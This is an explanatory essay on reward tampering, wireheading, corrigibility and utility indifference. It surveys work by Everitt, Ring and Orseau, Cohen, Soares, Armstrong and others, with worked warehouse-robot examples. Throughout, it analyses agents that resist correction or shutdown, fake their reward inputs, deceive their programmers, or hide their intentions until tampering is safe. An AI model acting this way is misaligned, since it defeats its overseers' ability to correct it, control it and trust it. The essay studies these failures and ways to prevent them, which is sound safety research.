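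Claim 2 of the 2021 paper is that the only kind of reason such an agent can have to influence its future reward function is to preserve it. A footnote defines "preserve" to mean that every policy that is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the present one. An agent that doubles all its rewards has therefore preserved its function in this sense.

The argument uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables can affect which others. The agent's action can affect its next reward function. That function affects the agent's next action, which affects the state of the world, and the present reward function scores that state. Three assumptions rule out any other way for the future reward function to affect the score. In the 2016 paper, all three were part of modification independence.

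The reward function has to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, an agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate, or to prevent them from switching the agent off. Suppose a customer gives a bonus worth 6 to any robot whose function favours small parcels. The realistic robot would then accept the swap, because it would get $3 + 6 = 9$ by its present function, which is more than 8.

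The function also has to be *uninformative* about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might edit its function just to see whether the user's reaction reveals something useful.

Finally, rewards must be *state-based*. The current reward function may score the future state of the world, but not the future settings of that function. Without this assumption, an agent could value a particular setting for its own sake.

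Everitt and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold fully in many real settings and recommend judging case by case how much the violations matter. The diagram is also limited because a route in it shows only that the agent might have a reason of that kind, whereas a missing route proves that it has none.

In their grid world with rocks and diamonds, the implemented function at first gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond, and the user's correction reverses both signs. A standard reinforcement learner uses the tiles that control the settings to make both +1, and collects rocks and diamonds alike. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. (An agent designed to ignore future changes neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds.)

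Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. Once the agent has moved everything it wants, it gets 1 per step with the original settings, 1 per step with the user's correction, and 2 per step with both signs positive. The correction is like the swap of the two parcels, in that a hedonistic agent choosing only between it and the original settings would be indifferent, apart from the effort of moving things. The hedonistic agent misbehaves because it gets more reward by making both signs positive. The realistic agent objects to the correction itself, because its successor would push the rock out of the goal area and bring in the diamond, which the present function scores as −1.

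So the realistic agent avoids tampering for the same reason it avoids correction. Everitt and colleagues (2016) list other ways such an agent can go wrong. If it is supposed to learn its utility function from experience, and learning works by changing the function, it will want to stop learning. If it is supposed to try unfamiliar actions occasionally, and these lower its expected utility, it may modify itself so that it never explores.

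### When a harmless edit is worth making or refusing

An agent is indifferent between two futures only if they have exactly the same value, so even a small advantage or disadvantage can make it prefer one. If doubling its rewards takes the robot one step, the edit delays the delivery and lowers the large parcel's value from 8 to $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$. The realistic robot then refuses the edit, though it would have been indifferent if the edit took no time.

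An agent can favor an edit because it reduces computation. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility takes computation time into account, so a program that does the same things faster counts as an improvement. The value of leaving the code alone includes any better rewrites the program might find later, so it rejects a small improvement if it would do better by waiting. It also misses every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there will always be true statements it cannot prove.

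Potential shaping can produce this kind of saving, because the robot doesn't have to look ahead if the potentials are the exact values. If looking ahead subtracts 0.1 from the robot's return, the robot expects $8 - 0.1 = 7.9$ without the edit and 8 with it, so it chooses the edit.

If the successor still has to learn, a realistic agent has to consider how the successor will behave while learning. An agent that foresaw the extra early deaths from potential shaping in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava world would reject the shaping, unless faster learning later made up for the losses.

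A successor that makes mistakes can also give a realistic agent a reason to rescale its rewards. Suppose the successor is the maximum-entropy robot described earlier, which picks the large parcel only 62% of the time. Its expected reward under the present function is $0.62 \times 8 + 0.38 \times 3 = 6.1$. Doubling its rewards makes it pick the large parcel more often, which raises this value to about 6.6. The agent would therefore prefer to keep doubling them. It is indifferent to scaling only if its successor always picks the best action.

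Other edits are harmless only while the environment stays the same. For example, the insurance payments for the printing press would make a successor keep running a worn press when it should sell it, a loss of $6 - 3.33 = 2.67$ by the original reward function. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the press will have worn out when the successor takes over, the expected loss is $0.1 \times 2.67 \approx 0.27$, so the agent refuses the edit. Doubling the rewards would cause no loss, however worn the press is.

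An edit can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that accept any edit they can prove will immediately raise their utility. An edit might let the agent use a more flexible model, which fits its existing data more closely. But if the range of possible models grows without limit, the agent loses the statistical guarantee that what it learns will hold for new data. An agent that looked far enough ahead would count this loss against the edit.

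Some edits change the agent's abilities as well as its goal. Hudson notes that an agent might then welcome an update it would otherwise resist. Swapping the parcels' rewards reduces what the realistic robot earns by its present reward function by 5. If the same update also made the robot fast enough to deliver three small parcels in a shift, its successor would earn 9 by the present function, and the robot would accept the new goal to gain the speed.

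## What follows for the classic argument that agents will wirehead?

In an experiment from 1954, a rat could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its own brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea of wireheading to this experiment. Researchers have long argued that a capable artificial agent would do something similar. Their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

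1. The agent takes the actions that it expects to bring the most reward.
2. A physical process, such as a program running on a computer, produces the reward.
3. The agent can alter this process, and knows that it can.
4. So the agent will make the process give the maximum reward at every step.
5. It will then guard the process against anyone who might restore it.

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument, applied to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it. Nick Bostrom discussed the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game agent tampering with the sensor that counts the score, and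 adds that an agent with such an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

The theorem about hedonistic agents proves that the first conclusion follows from the premises, at least for agents that can freely install any function. The second conclusion needs further assumptions, and the first premise is false for some agents.

### A box between the agent and the world

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the argument a formal setting. Their agent resembles AIXI, but everything it observes passes through a *delusion box*. At first the box passes on the world's output $o^e_t$ unchanged. At every step, however, the agent can give the box a new program $d$, and it then observes

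$$o_t = d(o^e_t).$$

The reward, a number from 0 to 1, is part of the observation. An agent that maximises reward therefore programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.

The agent will do this even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If the probability of a box is $P$, trying to use it is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward the agent expects without tampering, and the second term generously assumes perfect rewards in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

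$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will tamper by the time it is 67% sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 may not tamper until it is 91% sure. Doing well at the intended task can therefore delay tampering, but it rules tampering out only if the agent already gets the maximum reward.

Agents without a reward signal can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau considered one that tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, and another that tries to predict its next observation. The first programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success, and the second programs it to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from observations that it wrote itself.

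### Why goal preservation does not protect the reward

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine seem to support the prediction that agents will not wirehead, because an agent that judges edits by its current goal has no obvious reason to replace a demanding goal with a trivial one.

The two predictions are compatible because they concern different functions. If an agent's goal is to receive reward, the program that calculates the reward is part of its environment. The agent has a reason to preserve its goal of receiving reward, and it overwrites the program in pursuit of that goal. Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine would not keep an agent away from the delusion box. If the machine's utility function counts the rewards it receives, faking them increases its utility.

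In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximiser, an agent that scores possible futures with its current reward function instead of predicting what number the function will produce and trying to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this agent sees no benefit in installing a function that always returns the maximum. A reward maximiser will work against every attempt its designers make to stop it from wireheading, but Dewey's design removes this particular problem.

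Hibbard makes the same point about himself. He does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

Dewey's and Hibbard's agents are both realistic in the sense used above, so the first premise of the wireheading argument does not apply to them. This does not settle whether training produces agents to which the premise does apply.

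### What the agent does once its reward is constant

Setting every reward to a constant $c$ is the same as multiplying the old rewards by zero and adding $c$, so it is not one of the harmless edits. It makes every policy equally good, provided the agent keeps receiving $c$ whatever it does.

Under that condition, the agent has no reason to guard anything, so the second conclusion of the wireheading argument depends on the possibility that the reward will stop. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 has tampered with its reward. Unless it prevents them, its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off after each step, and it receives no reward once it is off.

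| Reward per step after tampering | Value if the operators may switch it off | Value if it prevents this | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71.4 | 100 | To stay on |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −3.6 | −5 | To be off |

An agent that can choose the constant picks the highest number available, so the last two rows apply only if that number is zero or negative. This could happen if the rewards are all penalties and the process cannot produce a positive number. An agent that has set its penalties to zero is indifferent to being switched off, because that also gives it zero.

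Whether the agent resists depends only on the gap between the constant reward and the reward it expects afterwards. If it expected to keep receiving 20 per step after the switch-off, it would not resist, just as a constant bonus is harmless if it continues after an episode ends. It would resist having its old reward function restored if it expected to receive less than 20 per step as a result.

When the gap is positive, the agent has an unusually strong reason to protect itself, because it has no competing aim. Any reduction in risk raises the agent's value, and far-sighted agents gain the most. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the risk of a switch-off from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the value from 50 to 91. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same cut raises it only from 4.8 to 5.0.

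Ring and Orseau proved a version of this result. They defined a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 when its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. They let the environment rewrite the code of a reward maximiser that has a delusion box, and showed that its best behaviour is identical to the survival agent's. The proof assumes that the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" agent that makes the box report a reward of 0, so the agent receives the maximum reward exactly when it keeps its original code.

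If the replacement also made the box report 1, the reward maximiser would have no reason to object, but the survival agent still would have one. The proof also assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works, though Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from an agent that is still learning.

The reward maximiser is well placed to defend itself because it can fake its reward while still seeing everything else accurately. To delude themselves, agents that pursue goals or predictions have to replace their view of the world with a false one, which makes danger harder to notice. A goal-seeker might look for a safe place before deluding itself, or it might pursue the real goal instead.

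The post *Wireheading as containment* proposes using wireheading to contain a powerful system by letting it satisfy itself with an internal simulation. This would remove the system's interest in the outside world only if nothing outside could interrupt its reward. The post acknowledges that the necessary hardware doesn't exist.

### Falsifying the inputs

An agent that uses the delusion box changes the inputs to its reward function but not the function itself. This is input tampering, and an agent may attempt it even if it refuses to edit its reward function.

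Suppose a scanner upstairs reads a label on the large parcel, and the warehouse robot's reward function gives 10 whenever the scanner reports that label. The robot could instead copy the label and send the scanner's message from the dock. That would earn 10 immediately, compared with $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ for delivering the parcel. Faking the message doesn't change the reward function, so the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic robots all prefer to fake it.

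The invariance theorems don't rule this out, since they compare one reward function with another and here there is only one. They do imply that no policy-invariant edit will fix the problem, because if faking the message is the best policy under the original function, it remains the best after any such edit. Doubling the rewards makes the fake worth 20 and the delivery 16. Potential shaping with the earlier rough guesses (1 at the dock, 5 upstairs) makes them worth 9 and 7. To remove the incentive, the designers would have to penalize faking the message by more than 2, prevent the robot from doing it, or base the reward on something else.

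*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the word "wireheading" for interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and treats it as one kind of reward hacking. It similarly concludes that designers can address other kinds by specifying the reward better, but that preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

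Hibbard's solution is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Such a robot knows that it copied the label, so it predicts that the parcel will still be at the dock and scores this future 0. The solution is only as reliable as the model. Hibbard accepts this, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures that are much simpler than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he says, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

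### When the agent has to learn what to value

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, calls the problem that Dewey's design solves the *easy* problem of wireheading, because the designers already have the right function and only need the agent to use it correctly. The *hard* problem arises when nobody can write the function down, as with an agent meant to do what a person wants. The agent then has to learn the function from evidence, and may prefer evidence that points to a function that is easier to satisfy.

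Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. Treating reward as evidence does not help on its own. Suppose a chess program can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose on purpose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. It can also set its reward sensor to report 1.

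If the program loses and sets the sensor to 1, the evidence fits only the hypothesis that losing is good. The program then becomes certain of that hypothesis and values the loss at 1, so it prefers this plan to playing on. Everitt and Hutter proved that without a further restriction, the agent assigns the same value to every action as an ordinary reward maximiser.

Their restriction uses two forecasts. One, $B(r \mid s)$, is the probability that the sensor will show reward $r$ in state $s$. The other, $C(r \mid s)$, is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, according to what the agent currently believes about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

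$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. Losing with the sensor stuck at 1 fails this test, because $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100% and $C$ gives it only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor passes, but its value is $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the program plays on.

For any permitted action $a$, the value simplifies to

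$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing that reward. The agent can still learn from rewards. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether it contains milk, but seeing milk should.

One test of the idea used a small model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the highest reward. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

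The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Designing an agent that meets this assumption is an open problem. Some inaccurate sensors can pass the test. If the two hypotheses about losing were equally likely, a sensor that reversed the sign of every reward would leave the forecast unchanged. The agent would have no incentive to install this sensor, but the rule would not forbid it.

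Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, study agents that continue to learn their reward function while they optimise it, so their actions can affect what they learn. An agent can also do this by changing people. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is uncertain about human preferences and might give people a drug that makes them easier to satisfy. Its sensors would then report their new preferences accurately. *The Pointers Problem* lists this kind of manipulation as a difficulty that would remain even if an agent could learn human values and represent them in its own concepts.

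### Can observations separate the signal from its meaning?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that rewards cannot teach an agent to care about what the rewards are supposed to indicate. Suppose the robot has received rewards only after deliveries. This record is equally consistent with reward coming from delivering parcels and with reward coming from a certain number appearing in a computer's memory, which so far has happened only after deliveries.

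The robot can test the hypotheses by changing the number in the memory without delivering anything. If it succeeds, it observes a high reward, which supports the hypothesis about the memory. If the designers respond to the attempt with a reward of 0, they put that 0 in the same memory, so the result is still consistent with the hypothesis. No reward could count against it, because the robot observes every reward through the signal.

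How much confidence the robot needs before it runs the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it earns 8 per shift from deliveries, could get 20 per shift by controlling the memory, and has to give up one shift's deliveries for the test. If it discounts by 0.8 per shift, honest work is worth $8/0.2 = 40$. A failed test leaves it with $0.8 \times 40 = 32$, and a successful one brings $20/0.2 = 100$. With a probability $p$ of success, the test is worthwhile if

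$$100p + 32(1-p) > 40,$$

or if $p$ is above 12%. With a discount factor of 0.99, 0.7% is enough. A robot that cared only about the present shift would need 40%. This is why Cohen and colleagues list short planning horizons among the possible remedies.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the six assumptions of the 2022 paper:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its rewards, at least as well as a human.
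2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the physical signal.
4. It can run a cheap experiment to separate the hypotheses.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

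The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere with its rewards, and the other two concern its chances of success. Cohen doesn't expect all of them to hold for every agent. A program that has only ever seen chess boards may strongly favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, since describing the whole world with a computer in it is much more complicated. He thinks this protection against wireheading will be rarer among agents that work in the real economy, because they need a model of the real world anyway.

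Critics mostly dispute that a trained agent would aim at reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that repeatedly faces unfamiliar video games and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of success, find out what produces reward and act accordingly. He argues that once the agent has learned this strategy for games, it would consider using it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

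In the discussion of Cohen's essay, a commenter replies that understanding where reward comes from is different from wanting it. A monk may know that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them, because they would change what he cares about. Cohen responds that the agent's deeper motives don't matter as long as it pursues reward, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wanted to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. This response is adequate for the video games, where everyone agrees that the agent seeks a high score. But it doesn't settle whether the agent would give up its other aims for reward outside the games, which is the point of the monk example.

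An agent with other aims might still interfere with its reward. The same commenter quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control its reward button so that nobody could use it to change its values. The AI would be doing this to preserve its goals, and it would gain nothing by holding the button down forever.

Cohen argues that the realistic agent, too, will try to secure whatever observations score highest if it judges futures by a fixed function of its observations. He considers edits to the function itself a "phantom" problem for an agent that plans with a model, because designers who give it a known reward function don't need to include that function in the model as something its actions can change. He also argues that the known solution to input tampering requires designers to supply an accurate model of the world by hand, which they can do only in simple settings.

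The commenter accepts that agents might interfere with their rewards but does not see how a catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to outcompete people for resources such as energy. That conclusion follows only if the agent's reward can still be interrupted and more resources always make an interruption less likely.

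### Is tampering the best policy?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, restate the wireheading argument for modern AI systems. Training software stores each reward in a computer's memory, and a capable agent may come to understand this. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks in return for fish, but can take the fish without doing the tricks once it has grown up and realised how strong it is.

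The comparison is meant to answer the objection that an agent that never tampered during training would not learn to tamper. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent could reinterpret its earlier rewards. Every rewarded action ended with a high number in memory, so an agent that wants reward generalises correctly if it writes the number there directly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* had similarly called reward hijacking the correct way for a reward maximiser to behave.

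They also expect the agent to hide its intentions until it can tamper safely. Waiting can be worth more to the agent, as the robot example illustrates. Suppose that a failed attempt gets the robot switched off permanently, and that its chance of success is 60% today but would be 90% after one more shift. Tampering today is worth $0.6 \times 100 = 60$. Working honestly for one shift and then tampering is worth $8 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 80$. The operators would learn nothing about the robot's plans from its good behaviour during that shift.

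These conclusions follow if the agent wants reward and can get more of it by taking control. They concern the best policy for such an agent, and a learning algorithm may not find that policy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case where ideal agents and trained ones behave very differently. The agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three "needs", for new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the agents received a reward for reducing them. If $D_t$ measures the total need at step $t$, this reward was

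$$D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

The sum telescopes, so no agent can collect more than the starting value of 0.75 in an episode. A discount factor on the second term and a final value of 0 would turn this into potential shaping, and every episode would then earn exactly 0.75. Without these changes, an agent benefits slightly from reducing the needs early.

Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero, which is input tampering. Because of the cap, this action cannot make abandoning the task worthwhile. Metoyer checked 200 layouts for each task, and in every one some route to the goal earned more than 0.75 in total, so an ideal agent would use the action once or twice and still finish the task.

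The trained agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the extra action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. With the action available, their choices stayed close to random throughout, so this was a failure to learn, which is very different from the calculated takeover that Bengio and colleagues describe. A tampering action can evidently keep an agent from learning its task even when its reward function gives it no reason to abandon that task.

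Penalizing the agents for each press helped if the penalty was large enough. In a simplified grid, an ideal agent stopped pressing the button at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on how fast the needs grew. The trained agents solved the first task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01, which was slightly too small to stop the ideal agent, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

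## Can an agent be made indifferent to edits that do change its behaviour?

A realistic agent refuses edits that would make its successor work against its present goal, so it protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that such an agent also has a reason to deceive its programmers. An agent that learns they meant to give it another goal serves its present one better if they never notice the mistake. Penalising deception might not help, because the agent would then try to mislead people in ways the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist correction. One way to try this is to make the agent exactly indifferent to whether the correction happens.

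### Paying the agent the difference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI system whose operators keep a finger on a detonator in case it turns against them. A capable system would first take control of the detonator. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, it would have no reason to bother. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, reduced the idea to one formula. Suppose an agent has the reward function $R_0$ and follows the policy $\pi_0$, and its designers want to switch it to $R_1$ and $\pi_1$. To remove any motive to resist or cause the switch, they pay the agent

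$$V(R_0 \mid \pi_0) - V(R_1 \mid \pi_1),$$

where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of its expected reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot expects a reward of 8 from the large parcel and 3 from the small one. The designers discover that it breaks the contents of large parcels and prepare a corrected reward function that gives 5 for the small parcel and 0 for the large one. A robot that counts the reward it will receive expects 8 without the correction and 5 with it, so a compensating reward of 3 would make it indifferent to the correction.

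| Payment with the correction | Small parcel afterwards | Large parcel afterwards | Attitude to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Would give up as much as 3 to prevent it |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | Indifferent |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | Would give up as much as 3 to cause it |

The small parcel is better by 5 in every row, because adding a constant doesn't affect choices made under one function. It does affect how a future with the old function compares with a future with the new one. The invariance theorems allow any constant, so the designers choose the one that makes the two futures equal in value.

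Soares and colleagues proved that the constant matters in the same way for an agent with a shutdown button. If the utility of shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility elsewhere to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get them to press it. An agent that can't reach its own button might then do something harmful so that its programmers shut it down.

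A payment of 3 would not satisfy a realistic robot. By its present function, its successor's small parcel is worth only 3, so it needs $8 - 3 = 5$, and the payment helps only if its present function counts payments. Soares and colleagues avoid this difficulty by putting both cases into a single utility function from the start:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone does.} \end{cases}$$

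Here $U_N$ is the normal goal, $U_S$ rewards shutting down, and $a_1$ is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The function $U$ itself never changes, so a realistic agent can foresee the switch without objecting to it. The adjustment is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The payment $f$ depends on $a_1$ because a fixed payment can go out of date. If the robot found a parcel worth 20 under its old function and 5 after the correction, a payment of 3 would leave it 12 short, and it would resist correction again. After a press, $f$ is a constant, so the agent maximises $U_S$ by shutting down. Before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues $U_N$ and believes that nobody will press the button.

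The designers need only the agent's estimates of its expected utility in each case, so they don't have to understand $U_N$. This is why Armstrong proposed the method for goals too complicated for people to follow.

### Conditional rewards, disbelief and a change of goal

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, separate three aims designers may have. One is an *event-dependent reward*, which depends on some event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to show who is old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. It gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human who checks 1% of guests finds that it made a mistake.

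Half the guests are adults, and the robot can judge this by appearance two thirds of the time. It earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by making the reward for a drink depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot can't change the answer, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. But then the real wristbands no longer control the reward, which is a drawback if people want to use them to direct the robot. Alternatively, the reward can count only the drinks served to guests whom a human has checked. The robot has no influence over who gets checked, and it usually can't tell who has been.

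Another aim is *effective disbelief*, which means that the agent acts as if some event $Z$ could never happen. The designers pay it a fixed amount $c$ whenever $Z$ occurs, whatever it has done. If $Z$ has a probability $p$ that the agent can't affect, a policy is worth

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,V_{\text{no } Z}(\pi).$$

This is a positive affine transformation of the policy's value without $Z$, so both rank policies the same way. The effect can be dangerous. A bet on a fair coin that wins 1 on tails and loses 100 on heads has an expected value of −49.5. An agent whose reward is fixed at 0 if the coin lands heads values the same bet at 0.5 and accepts it.

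The remaining aim is a *seamless transition*, in which the agent pursues $R$ until some moment and $R'$ afterwards, without preparing for the change. Just after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could still have expected under $R$, minus what it now expects under $R'$. If the concert robot switches from checking guests to selling drinks, each unnecessary wristband it hands out beforehand raises its expected income from drinks but lowers the corrective reward by the same amount, so it has no reason to hand out extras.

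Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this arrangement isn't stable, because an agent could delete the corrective reward without gaining or losing anything in expectation. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of $R'$. Subtracting 1% less would give the warehouse robot $8 - 0.99 \times 5 = 3.05$, and so a small incentive to keep the corrective reward.

### Interruptions that the agent doesn't learn to avoid

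Operators may also want to stop an agent for a while without changing its reward function. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies agents that are stopped while they are still learning. Suppose the operators stop the warehouse robot upstairs on 70% of its trips with the large parcel, and each stop ends the shift without a reward. Taking the large parcel then brings only $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 2.4$ on average, so a robot that learns from its average results will learn to avoid interruption by switching to the small parcel, which is worth 3.

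Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both revise the value of an action after each step, using these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, even if the agent didn't take it. Upstairs, the best action is the handover, so the lift keeps its value of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ however often the operators step in. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows. On most trips that action is the forced stop, so the lift's value falls to 2.4.

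Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't, but a small change to Sarsa fixes this. When an operator intervenes, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

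In their proof, an interruption is a temporary change to the agent's policy, as if the robot had itself decided to stop. If the operators locked the upstairs door instead, Q-learning would treat the lock as part of the environment and learn to avoid the lift. The proof also requires that interruptions sometimes fail at first, because a robot that always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The chance that an interruption succeeds can then rise slowly towards 100%.

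Armstrong uses the compensation formula to explain the result for Q-learning. The reward function is the same before and after the interruption, and the agent's value estimates don't depend on which policy it is following, so the required compensation is zero.

The result extends to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether it extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. Safe interruptibility is also the wrong goal for planned interruptions, because an agent that expects no interruption won't prepare for one. If a robot will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night, its operators want it to put down what it is carrying first.

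### Agents that overlook future changes

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reward function changes by deliberately making an agent unaware that such changes will affect its behaviour. This is why their grid-world agent ends up with diamonds. It sets out to collect rocks, doesn't foresee that meeting the user will change its plans, and follows the corrected function from the next step.

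This design needs only two of the three assumptions behind the result on realistic agents. It doesn't need the assumption that the reward function carries no information about the world, because the agent plans as if it will never look at later versions of the function.

This makes the agent plan poorly. It may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again. Like any ignorant agent, it also fails to protect its reward function from accidents. Compensation handles accidents better if the designers give it only for official corrections. The agent would then have a reason to prevent accidental changes, because it would not be compensated for the loss.

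### Why indifference falls short of cooperation

An indifferent agent neither resists correction nor helps with it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose software with a working stop function is worth 100 by $U_N$, and a shutdown would then be worth 0 by $U_S$. Leaving the function out saves a little time and raises the value by $U_N$ to 100.01, but a shutdown would then leave the machines running, which is worth −1,000 by $U_S$.

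| Software | No press | Press, before adjustment | Adjustment $f$ | Press, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop function | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Without stop function | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | 100.01 |

The adjustment compensates the agent for the harm it would do, so the agent leaves the stop function out. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent does this however small the saving and however large the harm. They say Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. Making the stop function matter more than anything else would not be enough either, because the agent might then spend enormous resources checking it again and again. They leave open how much an agent should give up to remain correctable.

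The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose $U_N$ gives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The adjustment makes a press worth the same amount, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands.

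Soares and colleagues think that evaluating the "no press" case by what an action would cause, rather than by what it would reveal, might solve this problem. In 2010, Armstrong recommended tying the switch to an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement. This would prevent the coin trick, but a person's decision to press a button isn't random in that way, and the agent can influence it.

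### When the agent can steer what it learns

Designers could also let the agent learn its reward function from people, so that a correction counts as information about a goal it already has. Everitt and colleagues (2021) show that such an agent can have a reason to keep the user's feedback informative. In their grid world, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out whether it should collect rocks or diamonds. But such an agent might also interrogate the user against their will, or ignore a genuine correction because it wrongly judges the correction uninformative.

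Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about its goal is enough to make an agent accept correction. If an agent had to maximise people's internal satisfaction but was unsure what satisfies them, it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the designers' mistake is in how they told it to learn.

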